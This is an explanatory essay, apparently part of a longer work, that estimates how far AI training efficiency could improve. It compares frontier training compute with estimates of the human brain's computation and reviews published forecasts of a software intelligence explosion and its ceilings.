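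Newer models made much faster progress than older ones. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that after one day Fable 5 had cut the number of training steps to 3,010, while GPT-5.5, one of the two models used in the May experiment, had cut it only to 3,234. Fable 5's best result took nearly nine days on eight chips, or about 1,700 chip-hours, and needed 17% fewer steps than the starting program. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods found this way would work for training large models. Agents can try thousands of ideas on a model this small, but a data centre that needs three months for each full training run could test very few of them at full scale.

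## The human brain as a measure of efficiency

Speedruns and training experiments measure how far known designs have come, but not how little computation a very different design might need. The human brain offers a separate comparison. It does all the intellectual work that people do on about 20 watts, so the computation it performs must be enough for a general intelligence, if someone can write the software. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) calls this amount of computation a budget that is big enough, and possibly much bigger than necessary, just as a better engineer might build a new bridge with far fewer bricks than the old one.

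### How much the brain computes

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to an estimate based on the brain's cells. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a branching fibre that meets other neurons at synapses. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. A simple model of a spike's effect on the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP, and he allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. He thinks this range plausibly covers learning, which changes the synapses over time, and that the brain's slower chemical signals would add little.

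His other methods avoid modelling every cell:

| Method | What it counts | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Spikes arriving at synapses, and the arithmetic needed to model each | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, simple program | Arithmetic needed to detect edges and motion, scaled up to the brain | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, neural network | Arithmetic needed to predict the retina's output, scaled up to the brain | 10^16 to 10^20 |
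| Visual cortex | Arithmetic needed to recognise images, scaled up to the brain | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Energy | The most operations that 20 watts could power | At most about 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | How fast signals move around the brain, compared with computers | From 10^14 or less to 3 × 10^17 |

The visual cortex estimate shows how much guesswork is involved. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's middle case then adds two assumptions that he calls "very made-up": that recognition as good as a person's would take 100 times as much computation, and that it occupies only 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second.

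Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is below 10%. In the data centre described earlier, each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and each copy of the first program uses 100 chips. If 10^15 is enough, a program as efficient as the brain would need only one chip's arithmetic.

### A lifetime of learning and a training run

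A person has lived 10^9 seconds by about age 32. At 10^15 FLOP per second, the brain has done 10^24 FLOP by then, the figure Forethought uses for a lifetime of learning. Carlsmith's range for the cells would put the total between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. The AI engineer Jacob Cannell gives 10^23 to 10^25 in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

On the estimates below, training a frontier model takes 1,000 to 5,000 times as much computation as a human lifetime. Grok 4's training run, the largest whose size is known, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a forum post, puts a more recent run at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and suggests that it produced Anthropic's Mythos 5. Both figures predate GPT-6. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Growth at that rate from Grok 4's release would have brought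 the largest run to roughly 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, 17 months later.

These numbers are rough, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they use. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* marks its figure for Claude Opus 4 as speculative and bases it partly on guesses about an earlier, smaller model. The figure for the brain is even less certain. A training run of 10^27 FLOP uses ten times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime if the brain uses 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 times as much if it uses 10^22. Forethought's comparison gave a gap of five orders of magnitude, but it assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP.

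Even a thousandfold gap would not mean that 99.9% of the training is wasted, because a frontier model learns law, medicine, dozens of languages and many facts that no single person knows. Cannell wrote that GPT-4 had far more stored knowledge than any person but lacked much of an expert's ability to reason about new problems. Training a model to know only what one well-educated adult knows would make the comparison fairer, but developers have little reason to do this.

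Counting only arithmetic also overstates what chips can do compared with the brain. In a follow-up post, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell estimates that a chip can do about 10^15 operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 numbers from memory. Each synapse in the brain both stores a weight and computes with it, so it doesn't have to fetch the weight from elsewhere. Cannell estimates that a lifetime of human learning would take 10^23 to 10^25 memory operations on a computer, more than the perhaps 10^22 used to train GPT-4.

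The data centre's 10,000 chips can do 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, so if arithmetic were the only limit, a program that learned as efficiently as a brain could train in little more than a day instead of three months. But fetching 10^23 numbers from memory would take about four months. Engineers usually avoid this delay by using each weight on many examples every time the chip fetches it. That is harder for a system that learns from one experience after another, as a person does, though many copies could learn in parallel and pool the results. Some of the brain's efficiency also comes from its hardware, and better code on ordinary chips may not be able to reproduce that part.

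### Words heard and words read

People also seem to learn from far fewer words than language models do. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion words over 64 years, at five a second, while GPT-3 was trained on roughly 100 billion. His human figure is too high, since it leaves no time for silence or sleep. Someone who heard or read 150 words a minute for five hours a day would reach about one billion by the age of 64, or about a hundredth of GPT-3's total. Cannell thinks GPT-4 may have been trained on around 10 trillion tokens, which would be nearly 10,000 times as much as that person takes in.

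People learn from more than words. Cannell counts one image, compressed to about 100,000 bits, for every word, and estimates that a person takes in 10^15 bits of experience in a lifetime. GPT-3 was trained on about 10^12 bits of text. A child sees a dog while hearing the word, but a language model has to work out the meaning from other words. Seeing what words refer to may explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it, because people who have been blind from birth learn language and become scientists.

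People also get better material. They choose what to read next partly by what they do not yet understand, rather than reading random paragraphs from the internet. The gains from filtering training text suggest that models benefit from similar selection, so some of the difference may be fairly easy to remove.

The brain's ability to learn from few words may also come partly from its size. Under the standard recipe of 20 tokens per weight, a network with 10^14 weights, about one per synapse, would train on 2 × 10^15 tokens. The brain learns from a tiny fraction of that. Large networks learn more from each example, so a company with little text and plenty of computation might also choose a huge model. Kim and colleagues showed with groups of models that computation can replace some data. A system that learns from few words may therefore still need a lot of computation.

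The comparison is closer for images. Vision models trained on a million labelled pictures do better than trained people on a standard test, and one model needed about 100 labels per category to match experts. But a person taking the test has already seen perhaps a billion unlabelled images.

*Brain Efficiency* claims that DeepMind's AlphaZero matched human champions at the board game Go after about 40,000 games, roughly what a professional plays in ten years. The 40,000 figure appears to come from an arithmetic mistake. Cannell describes the training as 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million positions, but he counts 4 million. Carlsmith reports that AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program, trained on about 5 million games, over 100 times as many as a professional plays in ten years. Cannell himself wrote in 2023 that AlphaZero had needed far more games than any expert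 plays.

### What evolution contributed

A newborn's brain is already the product of a very long search by evolution, so the figure of 10^24 FLOP seems to leave out most of the training. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky recalls an attempt to add up the computation done by every brain that existed before modern humans, which came to about 10^43 FLOP. The data centre would need more than 10^16 years to match that.

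But 10^43 measures the computation needed to find the design by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years. The efficient limit depends on how much computation the best design needs to train and run, not on how much it took to find. Published figures for training runs also leave out the search, which included failed experiments and decades of human research. Yudkowsky thought it predictable that engineers would find a method that needed less computation than repeating evolution, even before anyone knew what that method would be.

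The objection is stronger if evolution supplied knowledge as well as a way of learning, as Zador's work on the genome suggests. The 10^24 FLOP do not include the compute needed to acquire that knowledge. But algebra and programming are too recent for evolution to have supplied much specific knowledge of either. A developer could also give a new system a head start by copying weights from an old one.

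Yudkowsky rejects the comparison for a different reason. The brain uses 20 watts, but nobody concludes that the first general intelligence will too, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the brain to predict a date, as Ajeya Cotra did for Open Philanthropy in 2020. According to *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. It is less of a problem for the existence proof, which doesn't depend on how much computation the first system will need, but does still depend on Carlsmith's assumption that a fairly simple model of a synapse captures what matters.

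### How close the brain is to the limits of physics

Yudkowsky also thinks the brain is very far from the best possible machine, and part of his evidence comes from physics. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so the computer no longer holds any trace of the old value. Physical laws do not allow information to vanish, so the difference has to go into the surroundings as heat. Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum energy in 1961:

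E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At body temperature, about 310 degrees, E is 3 × 10^−21 joules, or roughly 0.02 electronvolts (eV), a unit for very small energies. Twenty watts could power about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith's energy figure comes from this rate, assuming each FLOP erases one bit.

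According to Yudkowsky, the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than this limit allows, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre before it can fire again. He contrasts this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes the cell's main energy carrier and may be close to 100% efficient. The enzyme is over 1.5 billion years old, whereas general intelligence is far more recent.

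Cannell replies that no practical computer could come near Landauer's figure. He makes three main points in *Brain Efficiency*:

- A bit held with only 0.02 eV is almost as likely to be wrong as right. A chip with billions of switches needs very reliable ones, which takes about 1 eV each.
- Signals lose energy along the wires. Given the length of the brain's wiring, he calculates that signalling needs at least 0.1 to 1 watt.
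- A synapse does something like a multiplication, using a current whose strength can vary. Doing this as precisely as an 8-bit number takes about 100,000 charged particles and several thousand eV.

He estimates that the brain does 10^14 to 10^15 such operations a second, which would need at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. He puts the brain's power use at about 10 watts, within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size. He also thinks the brain is slow because running faster would take too much power. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a chip's clock, and an equally efficient machine running at a chip's speed would need 10 megawatts.

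*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (DaemonicSigil, 2023), a pseudonymous forum reply, argues that physics does not require any of this energy use. When a machine erases a bit, it could in principle recover most of the energy that made the bit reliable. It could multiply digitally, which for two 8-bit numbers requires a minimum of less than 0.32 eV. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

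Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, as all brains and commercial chips do. Nobody knows how to build a practical reversible computer, which would recover this energy. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023) calls DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing because it relies on such exotic machines.

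The two sides are mostly comparing the brain with different limits. A brain that runs on 10 watts and does 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second uses 60,000 to 600,000 eV per operation. If a multiplication needs 6,000 eV, the figure DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell, the brain uses 10 to 100 times the minimum. If it needs 0.32 eV, the brain uses 200,000 to 2 million times the minimum, a range that includes Yudkowsky's half a million. So Yudkowsky is roughly right about Landauer's limit, and Cannell may be right about machines that people know how to build. Physicists whom Carlsmith consulted were also divided. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert presumed that evolution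 had optimised the brain heavily for energy, because energy is so hard for an animal to get.

### What energy has to do with code

The energy a task takes is the number of operations multiplied by the energy of each one. The chip largely determines the energy per operation, and the program determines the number of operations. Stockfish's developers reduced the computation needed for a given level of play 32-fold without making any processor more efficient. Similarly, a brain could spend the least possible energy on every spike and still use a thousand times more spikes than a better method of thinking would need. A commenter on DaemonicSigil's post raised this objection to Cannell, saying that nobody expects an AI to improve the thermodynamics of its chips by rewriting its code.

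Yudkowsky argues that a designer with fast chips should be able to build intelligence with less total computation, because some tasks take far fewer operations when each step can use the result of the last. A chip can do a billion steps in sequence every second, and a neuron about a hundred. Cannell objects that a chip doing one instruction at a time leaves nearly all of its 100 billion transistors idle, and that the AI systems that work are highly parallel. This shows that running everything in sequence would be slow, but a program might still save operations by doing some of its work in sequence and the rest in parallel.

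Cannell links energy to code mainly through evolution. He argues that if evolution brought the brain's hardware close to the practical limit, it probably did the same for the brain's way of learning, since it produced both over the same period. He adds that large brains evolved separately in primates, whales and elephants, and that AI researchers arrived at neural networks too. Artificial vision networks learn to detect much the same simple features as the first visual area of the cortex. People can recognise a complex scene in a tenth of a second, and each stage of processing takes about a hundredth of a second, so the brain must do it in about a dozen stages. He doubts that a design many orders of magnitude better remains to be found.

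His critics reply that this evidence is mostly about vision, which animals have depended on for hundreds of millions of years. Evolution had far less time to optimise the brain for science or mathematics. Cannell concedes in a footnote to *Brain Efficiency* that the case for inefficiency is "quite strong" for recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers. Another commenter on DaemonicSigil's post noted that people differ much more in intellectual ability than in how much energy their brains use, which would be odd if everyone's mental software were near its limit. Cannell attributes the differences partly to experience and says evolution tends to preserve variety. He also calls his argument about software "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

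The inference from hardware to software does seem weak. Every animal with neurons benefits from spikes that use less energy, so evolution had hundreds of millions of years and countless species in which to reduce that energy use. Better methods of abstract reasoning could have helped very few of those species.

Even if Cannell is right about the brain, today's AI models could still have a lot of room to improve. He estimates that training a system equal to the brain on ordinary chips would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, after allowing for the chips' slow memory. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP uses 10 to 1,000 times as much, though some of the extra compute goes toward its wider knowledge.

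## Estimates of how much improvement remains

If no program could learn more efficiently than the brain, little room for improvement would remain, because on Cannell's figures the gap between today's largest training runs and the brain is only one to three orders of magnitude. Most published estimates are higher, because their authors expect software to overtake the brain and keep improving. The most detailed, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, gives a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. It measures from the first AI that can do all the work of AI researchers, which is roughly the minimum-viable system described earlier.

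### Up to the brain and past it

Forethought uses the common estimate of 10^24 FLOP for a lifetime of human learning and assumes that the first such system needs 10^28 FLOP to train. The largest training runs of 2026 are probably within a factor of ten of 10^28. If the trained system accomplishes as much per operation as a human expert's brain, its training was 10,000 times less efficient than the expert's learning. Both compute figures could be far off, so Forethought puts the gap at two to six orders of magnitude instead of exactly four.

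The rest of the estimate concerns how far a program could go beyond human learning. It is the product of seven factors, three of which share a row in this table.

| Source of improvement | Gain over human learning |
|---|---|
| Learning from much more data than a lifetime provides | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Learning only from relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Learning from better material | 3 to 300 times |
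| Matching the best human learners, escaping the brain's biological constraints, and coordinating without language | 27 to 10,000 times for the three together |
| Other fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning | 3 to 30 times |
| All seven multiplied | About 7,300 to 9 × 10^13 times |

People spend little of their lives learning what their work requires. An expert in machine learning studies relevant material for at most eight hours a day, and has also spent time on unrelated subjects such as history and poetry. Much of that material could also be clearer, as anyone who has switched from a bad textbook to a good one knows.

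Biology limits the brain in other ways. One example in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) is that the brain can't share weights. A computer can use one set of weights to look for an edge at every point in an image, but each synapse sits in one place and has to learn separately. People also have to put what they know into words before anyone else can learn it, while copies of a program could exchange weights directly.

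The last factor is the hardest to defend. In the LessWrong discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a critic asked why this factor was 3 to 30 times and not 300 or 3 million, since the known limits of physics barely constrain it. Davidson replied that it stands for "all other possible improvements" and is "especially ungrounded". He had asked various people how software might surpass the brain and to guess the size of each gain, then had others review the answers. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than his range.

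### Whether the brain has too little data

The largest factor comes from applying the Chinchilla recipe to the brain. Forethought treats each synapse as a weight and each second of life as one piece of data, so thirty years provide about 10^9 pieces, compared with the 2 × 10^15 that would be optimal under the recipe. A smaller network with more data should therefore do as well with much less computation. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, calculated for the paper that this would reduce the computation by 4.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 30,000.

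The calculation uses the loss formula given earlier, which describes language models, and there is good reason to doubt that it also describes brains. With 10^14 weights and 10^9 tokens, the term for model size nearly vanishes, and almost all the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. With the published Chinchilla constants, the network that needs the least compute to train to the same loss has roughly 300 million weights, a fifth as many as GPT-2, and trains on about 8 billion tokens. Such a network would not equal a human mind, so people must learn far more from each piece of data than the formula implies.

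One explanation is that a second of sight and sound contains much more information than a token. Another is that the brain has a better way of learning. More data could still help in either case, since someone who could study for a thousand years would presumably understand more than anyone alive. That makes the low end of this factor, 10 times, fairly plausible, but the calculation gives little support to the high end of 100,000 times.

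Without this factor, the gain beyond human learning is about 730 to 9 × 10^8 times. Matching human learning adds another 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, for a total of about 5 to 15 orders of magnitude. This is close to the published range of 6 to 16 only because Forethought had already cut its top figure.

### Why the top figure is lower than the sum

The seven high ends multiply to almost 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought uses a cap of 10. The paper first gave the total as 12. Davidson corrected the sum after a commenter added it up again, but left the cap unchanged.

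One reason for the cap is that the factors overlap. A student who skips irrelevant books is already learning from better material, and some fast learners may be fast because they choose well what to read. Multiplying the factors counts such gains twice. All seven factors are also unlikely to be at their high ends together. If they were independent and each were uniformly distributed over its range in orders of magnitude, their product would have a 90% chance of falling between about 6.6 and 11.2 orders of magnitude. That supports a cap near 10, but it also suggests that the low end of 4 is too low if the individual ranges are right.

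Forethought also cited historical evidence against a higher cap. Epoch AI had found that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell about a hundredfold in three years, and had not found a much larger gain over any period. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that this evidence is about reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, whereas the estimate is about how much ability can rise without more computation. Davidson agreed that this weakens the case.

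Suppose the first general intelligence takes 10^28 FLOP to train. If 16 orders of magnitude, the top of the range, meant a reduction in the computation needed for the same ability, someone could train an equally able system with 10^12 FLOP, which one data-centre chip performs in a thousandth of a second. That is only enough to run a model with 7 billion weights for about 70 tokens, so training a general intelligence with it looks impossible. Forethought similarly observes that a basic calculator will never have the computing power to match a top human expert.

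If computation stays at 10^28 FLOP, the same 16 orders of magnitude mean that the best program would be as capable as one trained with the original method and 10^44 FLOP. Such a program is not obviously impossible, but no one could check the comparison. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, assumes that waste heat limits computation on Earth to about 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. At that rate, training with the original method would take 500,000 years.

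An estimate of this kind therefore describes ability in units of computation, and part of the gain may appear only at large scale, as it did with the transformer. The estimate does not mean that the data centre could run 10^16 times as many copies of the first program. Effective compute for training, which counts both chips and software, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so Forethought equates its range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude with 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

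### Other estimates

The figure of 12 orders of magnitude mentioned earlier comes from an older Forethought note. The note started from a gap of 5 orders of magnitude between GPT-6 and human learning, added the same 4 to 10 for improvements beyond the brain, and took the midpoint of the resulting range of 9 to 15.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the same gap and conclude that the upper bound is probably far beyond the brain. In their faster scenario, software becomes a billion times as efficient in ten years. They attribute a factor of about a thousand to recent trends and the remaining factor of a million to AI systems that improve AI software. Their agreement with Forethought adds little support, because both use the same figure for the brain and the same argument that the brain has too little data.

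*GATE* sets a much lower ceiling. By default, software can become 10,000 times as efficient as it was at the start of 2025, according to the paper's table of settings, or 100,000 times, according to the accompanying text. Users can choose any limit from 50 times to 100 million times. *GATE* calls the number highly speculative and offers three rough arguments for it.

The first estimate starts from a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, which gives the number of weights a network needs to fit a set of examples smoothly. Epoch AI applied it to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and concluded that about 10^11 FLOP might be enough to train a good image classifier. A leading classifier had used 4 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gap is ten orders of magnitude. But the theorem depends on the number of examples, and the calculation used the number of categories, 1,000, instead. ImageNet has about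 1.28 million training pictures, and with that number the same method gives about 10^17 FLOP and a gap of four to five orders of magnitude.

The second argument compares the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime with Davidson's earlier guess that training a general intelligence would take 10^36 FLOP, which gives twelve orders of magnitude of possible improvement. That guess now looks much too high, since Forethought assumes 10^28. The third argument is that algorithms had improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and would more likely than not improve by another four. The default is close to this last figure, which is a forecast of progress and only weak evidence of where it must end.

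The lowest number comes from Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who, according to Forethought, doubted in 2025 that a software-only intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. They could be right even if the limit of efficiency is ten orders of magnitude away, because a feedback loop can weaken long before possible improvements run out.

These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because Forethought estimated the limit for any program, *GATE* sets a ceiling for deep learning as now practised, and Erdil and Barnett discussed how long self-improvement would continue. The evidence for a gap of a few orders of magnitude between current training and human learning is reasonable, though it depends on the uncertain figure for the brain. Beyond that, every published number is mostly a guess. The guesses all leave room for improvement beyond the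 brain, and the arguments about material and biological constraints make that likely, but neither gives a basis for choosing between a further three orders of magnitude and a further ten.

### How a ceiling slows growth

The distance to the limit affects progress long before anyone reaches it. Forethought's growth model depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. AI systems do the research, so each doubling of efficiency also increases the amount of research. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more. The rule is:

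next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p, about 0.3 in the main case, accounts for diminishing returns to adding research labour. If r stayed above 1, efficiency would become infinite in finite time. To avoid this, Forethought subtracts a fixed amount from r after every doubling, so that r reaches zero at the ceiling and progress stops.

Suppose the ceiling is 40 doublings away, or twelve orders of magnitude. Suppose also that r starts at 1.2, the paper's median, and that the first doubling takes 11 days, eight times as fast as the paper's estimate for recent years. The first ten doublings then take about three and a half months, the next ten about four months, and the ten after that about 20 months. The 37th doubling takes about 70 years. By then software has improved more than a billionfold, but the last few doublings would take too long to achieve in practice.

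Progress in this example speeds up only for the first seven doublings, after which r is below 1. With a starting value of 1.2, r always falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling, counted in orders of magnitude. If the ceiling is six orders of magnitude away, the acceleration ends after one, and if it is sixteen away, after fewer than three. Someone can therefore accept Forethought's low figure for the limit and still expect an explosive phase about as short as the one Erdil and Barnett expect.

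*GATE* models the ceiling more simply, by multiplying the growth rate by the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that remains. If the ceiling is four orders of magnitude above the starting point, software that has already improved by two orders of magnitude grows at half the rate it would without a ceiling.

There is little evidence for either rule. Forethought allows that returns might fall much sooner, or might not fall until software is within one order of magnitude of the limit. The choice of ceiling matters most for the extreme outcomes. In Forethought's simulations, there is about a 60% chance that software alone produces more than three years of AI progress in a single year, and just under a 20% chance that it produces more than ten. When Davidson raised the cap on improvements beyond the brain from 10 orders of magnitude to 16, the chance of more than three years hardly changed,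 but the chance of more than ten rose by about 10 percentage points.

### Where progress might stop first

These models assume that progress ends at the best possible program. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks it could end well before that. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner has to do experiments to learn about the world, and cannot win every game or predict every chaotic system.
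- **Intelligence per unit of resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far from the limits of physics.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may be far less capable than the best program of any kind that uses the same computation.
- **Training data.** The available data leave out much of what people know, especially things they rarely put into words.
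- **Earlier limits.** Progress may stall before any of these because of the shortcomings of the AI that started the process.

Better hardware would add to the gains from software. Forethought estimates that current chip technology could become about 200 times as energy-efficient, and that chips near Landauer's limit would be about 6.5 orders of magnitude more efficient than today's. Reversible computers might be even more efficient.

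The last item on Ord's list matters most for a data centre with fixed chips. A system that improves itself by adding parts may become so large and complicated that it can no longer find changes that help. It may also be good at refining neural networks but unable to invent a replacement, and so stop at the best neural network it could find. Two systems with different starting designs could then stop at different levels, contrary to Yampolskiy's suggestion that self-improving systems would all converge on one design.

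Ord also expects a limit on the speed of improvement. Each round takes some minimum time, from seconds for changing the code that organises a model's work to months for training a new model. The quick rounds change only a small part of the system, so he thinks they would soon stop helping if the model stayed the same. If each full round improves the system by the same proportion and cannot become any shorter, progress settles into steady exponential growth, however much improvement remains possible. He thinks that would plausibly last until the system nears one of the ceilings.

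### When experiments run short

Progress could stall early if researchers lack the computation to run experiments. If each full training run takes three months, the data centre's researchers could test at most four ideas a year at full size, even if AI systems proposed thousands every day. Forethought mentions this as a reason returns might fall well before software reaches the limit, since many orders of magnitude of improvement might require huge experiments that nobody can run.

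The usual reply is that smaller experiments may be enough. The same data centre could run 400 tests a year at a hundredth of full size, and better researchers would waste fewer of them. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, guessed that a tenfold cut in computation would slow their own work by only 40%. Forethought adds that the largest models have grown along with the supply of chips in recent years, so AI companies have not been able to run many more full-size experiments, yet software has kept improving.

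Forethought's model lies between these views. In it, each human researcher is replaced by 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Under the model's median settings, progress becomes only about 15 times as fast, because the computation available for experiments stays the same and many of the systems hinder each other's work. The paper then uses a more cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Five researchers it cites guessed that such a workforce would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast.

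These guesses come from people who have always had a growing supply of chips, which may have made progress look easier than it would be with a fixed supply. Each new scale of hardware let researchers test methods they could not test before, and they may have been finding the easy improvements at each scale. The first automated researchers, with fixed chips, would have no new scale to explore. To allow for this, Forethought compared two measures of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 16 months when measured by the computation needed for a fixed level of performance, and every 9 months by the other measure. On that basis, Forethought lowered r from about 3 to 1.7, the largest downward adjustment in its estimate.

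More efficient software would make full-size experiments cheaper only if engineers kept their models' capability the same. Halving the training cost would then double the number of experiments they could run on the same budget.

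## How efficiency turns into capability

A company that cuts the computation its AI needs can use the savings to run more copies, run each copy faster, or build a better model. The value of the remaining efficiency gains depends on how far these uses can substitute for one another.

More copies are the easiest to get because they need no further training. They help most with work that splits into independent parts, such as checking 100,000 files for errors. They help less when they all produce the same ideas, or when each step of a problem depends on the one before.

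Faster thinking helps with long chains of steps. At a thousand times the speed, a copy would finish a month of thinking in about 43 minutes. But a language model writes one token at a time, and chips can use each weight they fetch for many copies at once, so extra copies usually cost less than extra speed. A smaller model is faster because it has fewer weights to fetch. Even a very fast researcher has to wait for experiments. At 120 times human speed, it could do 30 years of human thinking while a three-month training run finishes.

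A better model may find an approach that no number of weaker copies would find. The effect of a better model is the hardest of the three to predict.

### Greenblatt's conversion

Forethought reports Ryan Greenblatt's rough estimate that a millionfold increase in effective compute might allow 1,000 times as many copies of an AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. Forethought applies this to a company that starts with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would end up with 30 million AI researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person. Each would surpass the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert surpasses a median expert.

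The gains in copies and speed multiply to 4,000. If the rest of the million goes into the computation behind each step of thought, every copy gets the equivalent of 250 times as much as before. The conversion depends on several assumptions:

- Each doubling of effective compute keeps improving ability by as much as it has in recent years, even after the systems have passed the best human experts.
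- Better software has the same effect on ability as more chips would.
- Running a model becomes cheaper by about as much as training one does.
- The gap between a median and a top expert is a usable unit, and one can keep adding such units above the top expert.

The assumption about the computation needed to run each copy could easily fail. Under the standard recipe, a developer increases the weights and the text together, so training computation grows with the square of the model's size. Suppose a new method reaches the same ability with a thousandth of the weights and a thousandth of the text. Training takes a millionth of the computation, but running each copy takes a thousandth. The engineers could run Greenblatt's 1,000 times as many copies, but only at the original speed and ability.

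The assumption about ability is harder to check, because doing so requires predicting how an increase in effective compute affects a model. Researchers have a formula for its effect on how well a model predicts text.

### What the scaling law predicts

The formula given earlier for a model with N weights and D tokens of training text was L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. If a developer always strikes the best balance between weights and text, the formula reduces to one in terms of the total computation C:

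L = E + K/C^γ, where γ = αβ/(α + β)

K is another constant. The irreducible loss E stays the same however much computation the developer uses, because much of what people write is unpredictable. Even a perfect predictor can only guess the name that follows "My sister's name is". The rest of the loss shrinks by the same fraction each time C increases tenfold.

The table compares the constants in the 2022 Chinchilla paper with a 2024 refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, who recovered the paper's data from its charts and found that the original constants fitted the data poorly. The starting point is 10^26 FLOP, a little more than the data centre can do in three months.

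| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent, γ | 0.154 | 0.178 |
| Rest of the loss at 10^26 FLOP | 0.109 | 0.063 |
| After 6 more orders of magnitude | 0.013 (12% of it) | 0.005 (8.5%) |
| After 12 more orders of magnitude | 0.0016 (1.4%) | 0.0005 (0.7%) |

A millionfold gain in effective compute would therefore remove about 90% of the avoidable loss, and a trillionfold gain about 99%. The total loss would hardly change, because most of it is already irreducible. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a model with a perplexity of 6 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among six equally likely tokens. By the 2022 fit, a trillionfold gain would lower perplexity from 6.04 to 5.43.

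These figures extrapolate the formula far beyond the models it was fitted to. At 10^32 FLOP, the best balance of model size and training data takes between 10^16 and 10^17 tokens, probably more than the whole public web contains. Better software could help only by training models equally well on far less text.

### Why the floor says little about ability

A model can be close to the lowest possible loss and still have much room to improve, because loss is an average over every token and most tokens require little thought. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult deduction, and the probability a model gives the right answer on those tokens rises from 1% to 99%. The model goes from almost never making the deduction to almost always making it, but its average loss falls by only 0.00046. By the 2024 refit, the total avoidable loss left after twelve orders of magnitude is about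 the same size.

A predictor that reached the floor for all text would be far beyond human ability in many subjects. For example, a web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The predictor would have to find the factors, which no person can do for numbers of a few hundred digits.

But the fitted value of E may not be the true minimum. It is the level at which the loss seems to flatten out for one family of models, and a different design might find patterns that these models treat as noise. The two fits' values of E differ by 0.13, which is more than the avoidable loss that either fit gives at 10^26 FLOP. With the 2022 constants, the predicted loss of a model trained with that much computation is lower than the refit's minimum for any model.

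### Perplexity as a limit on AI

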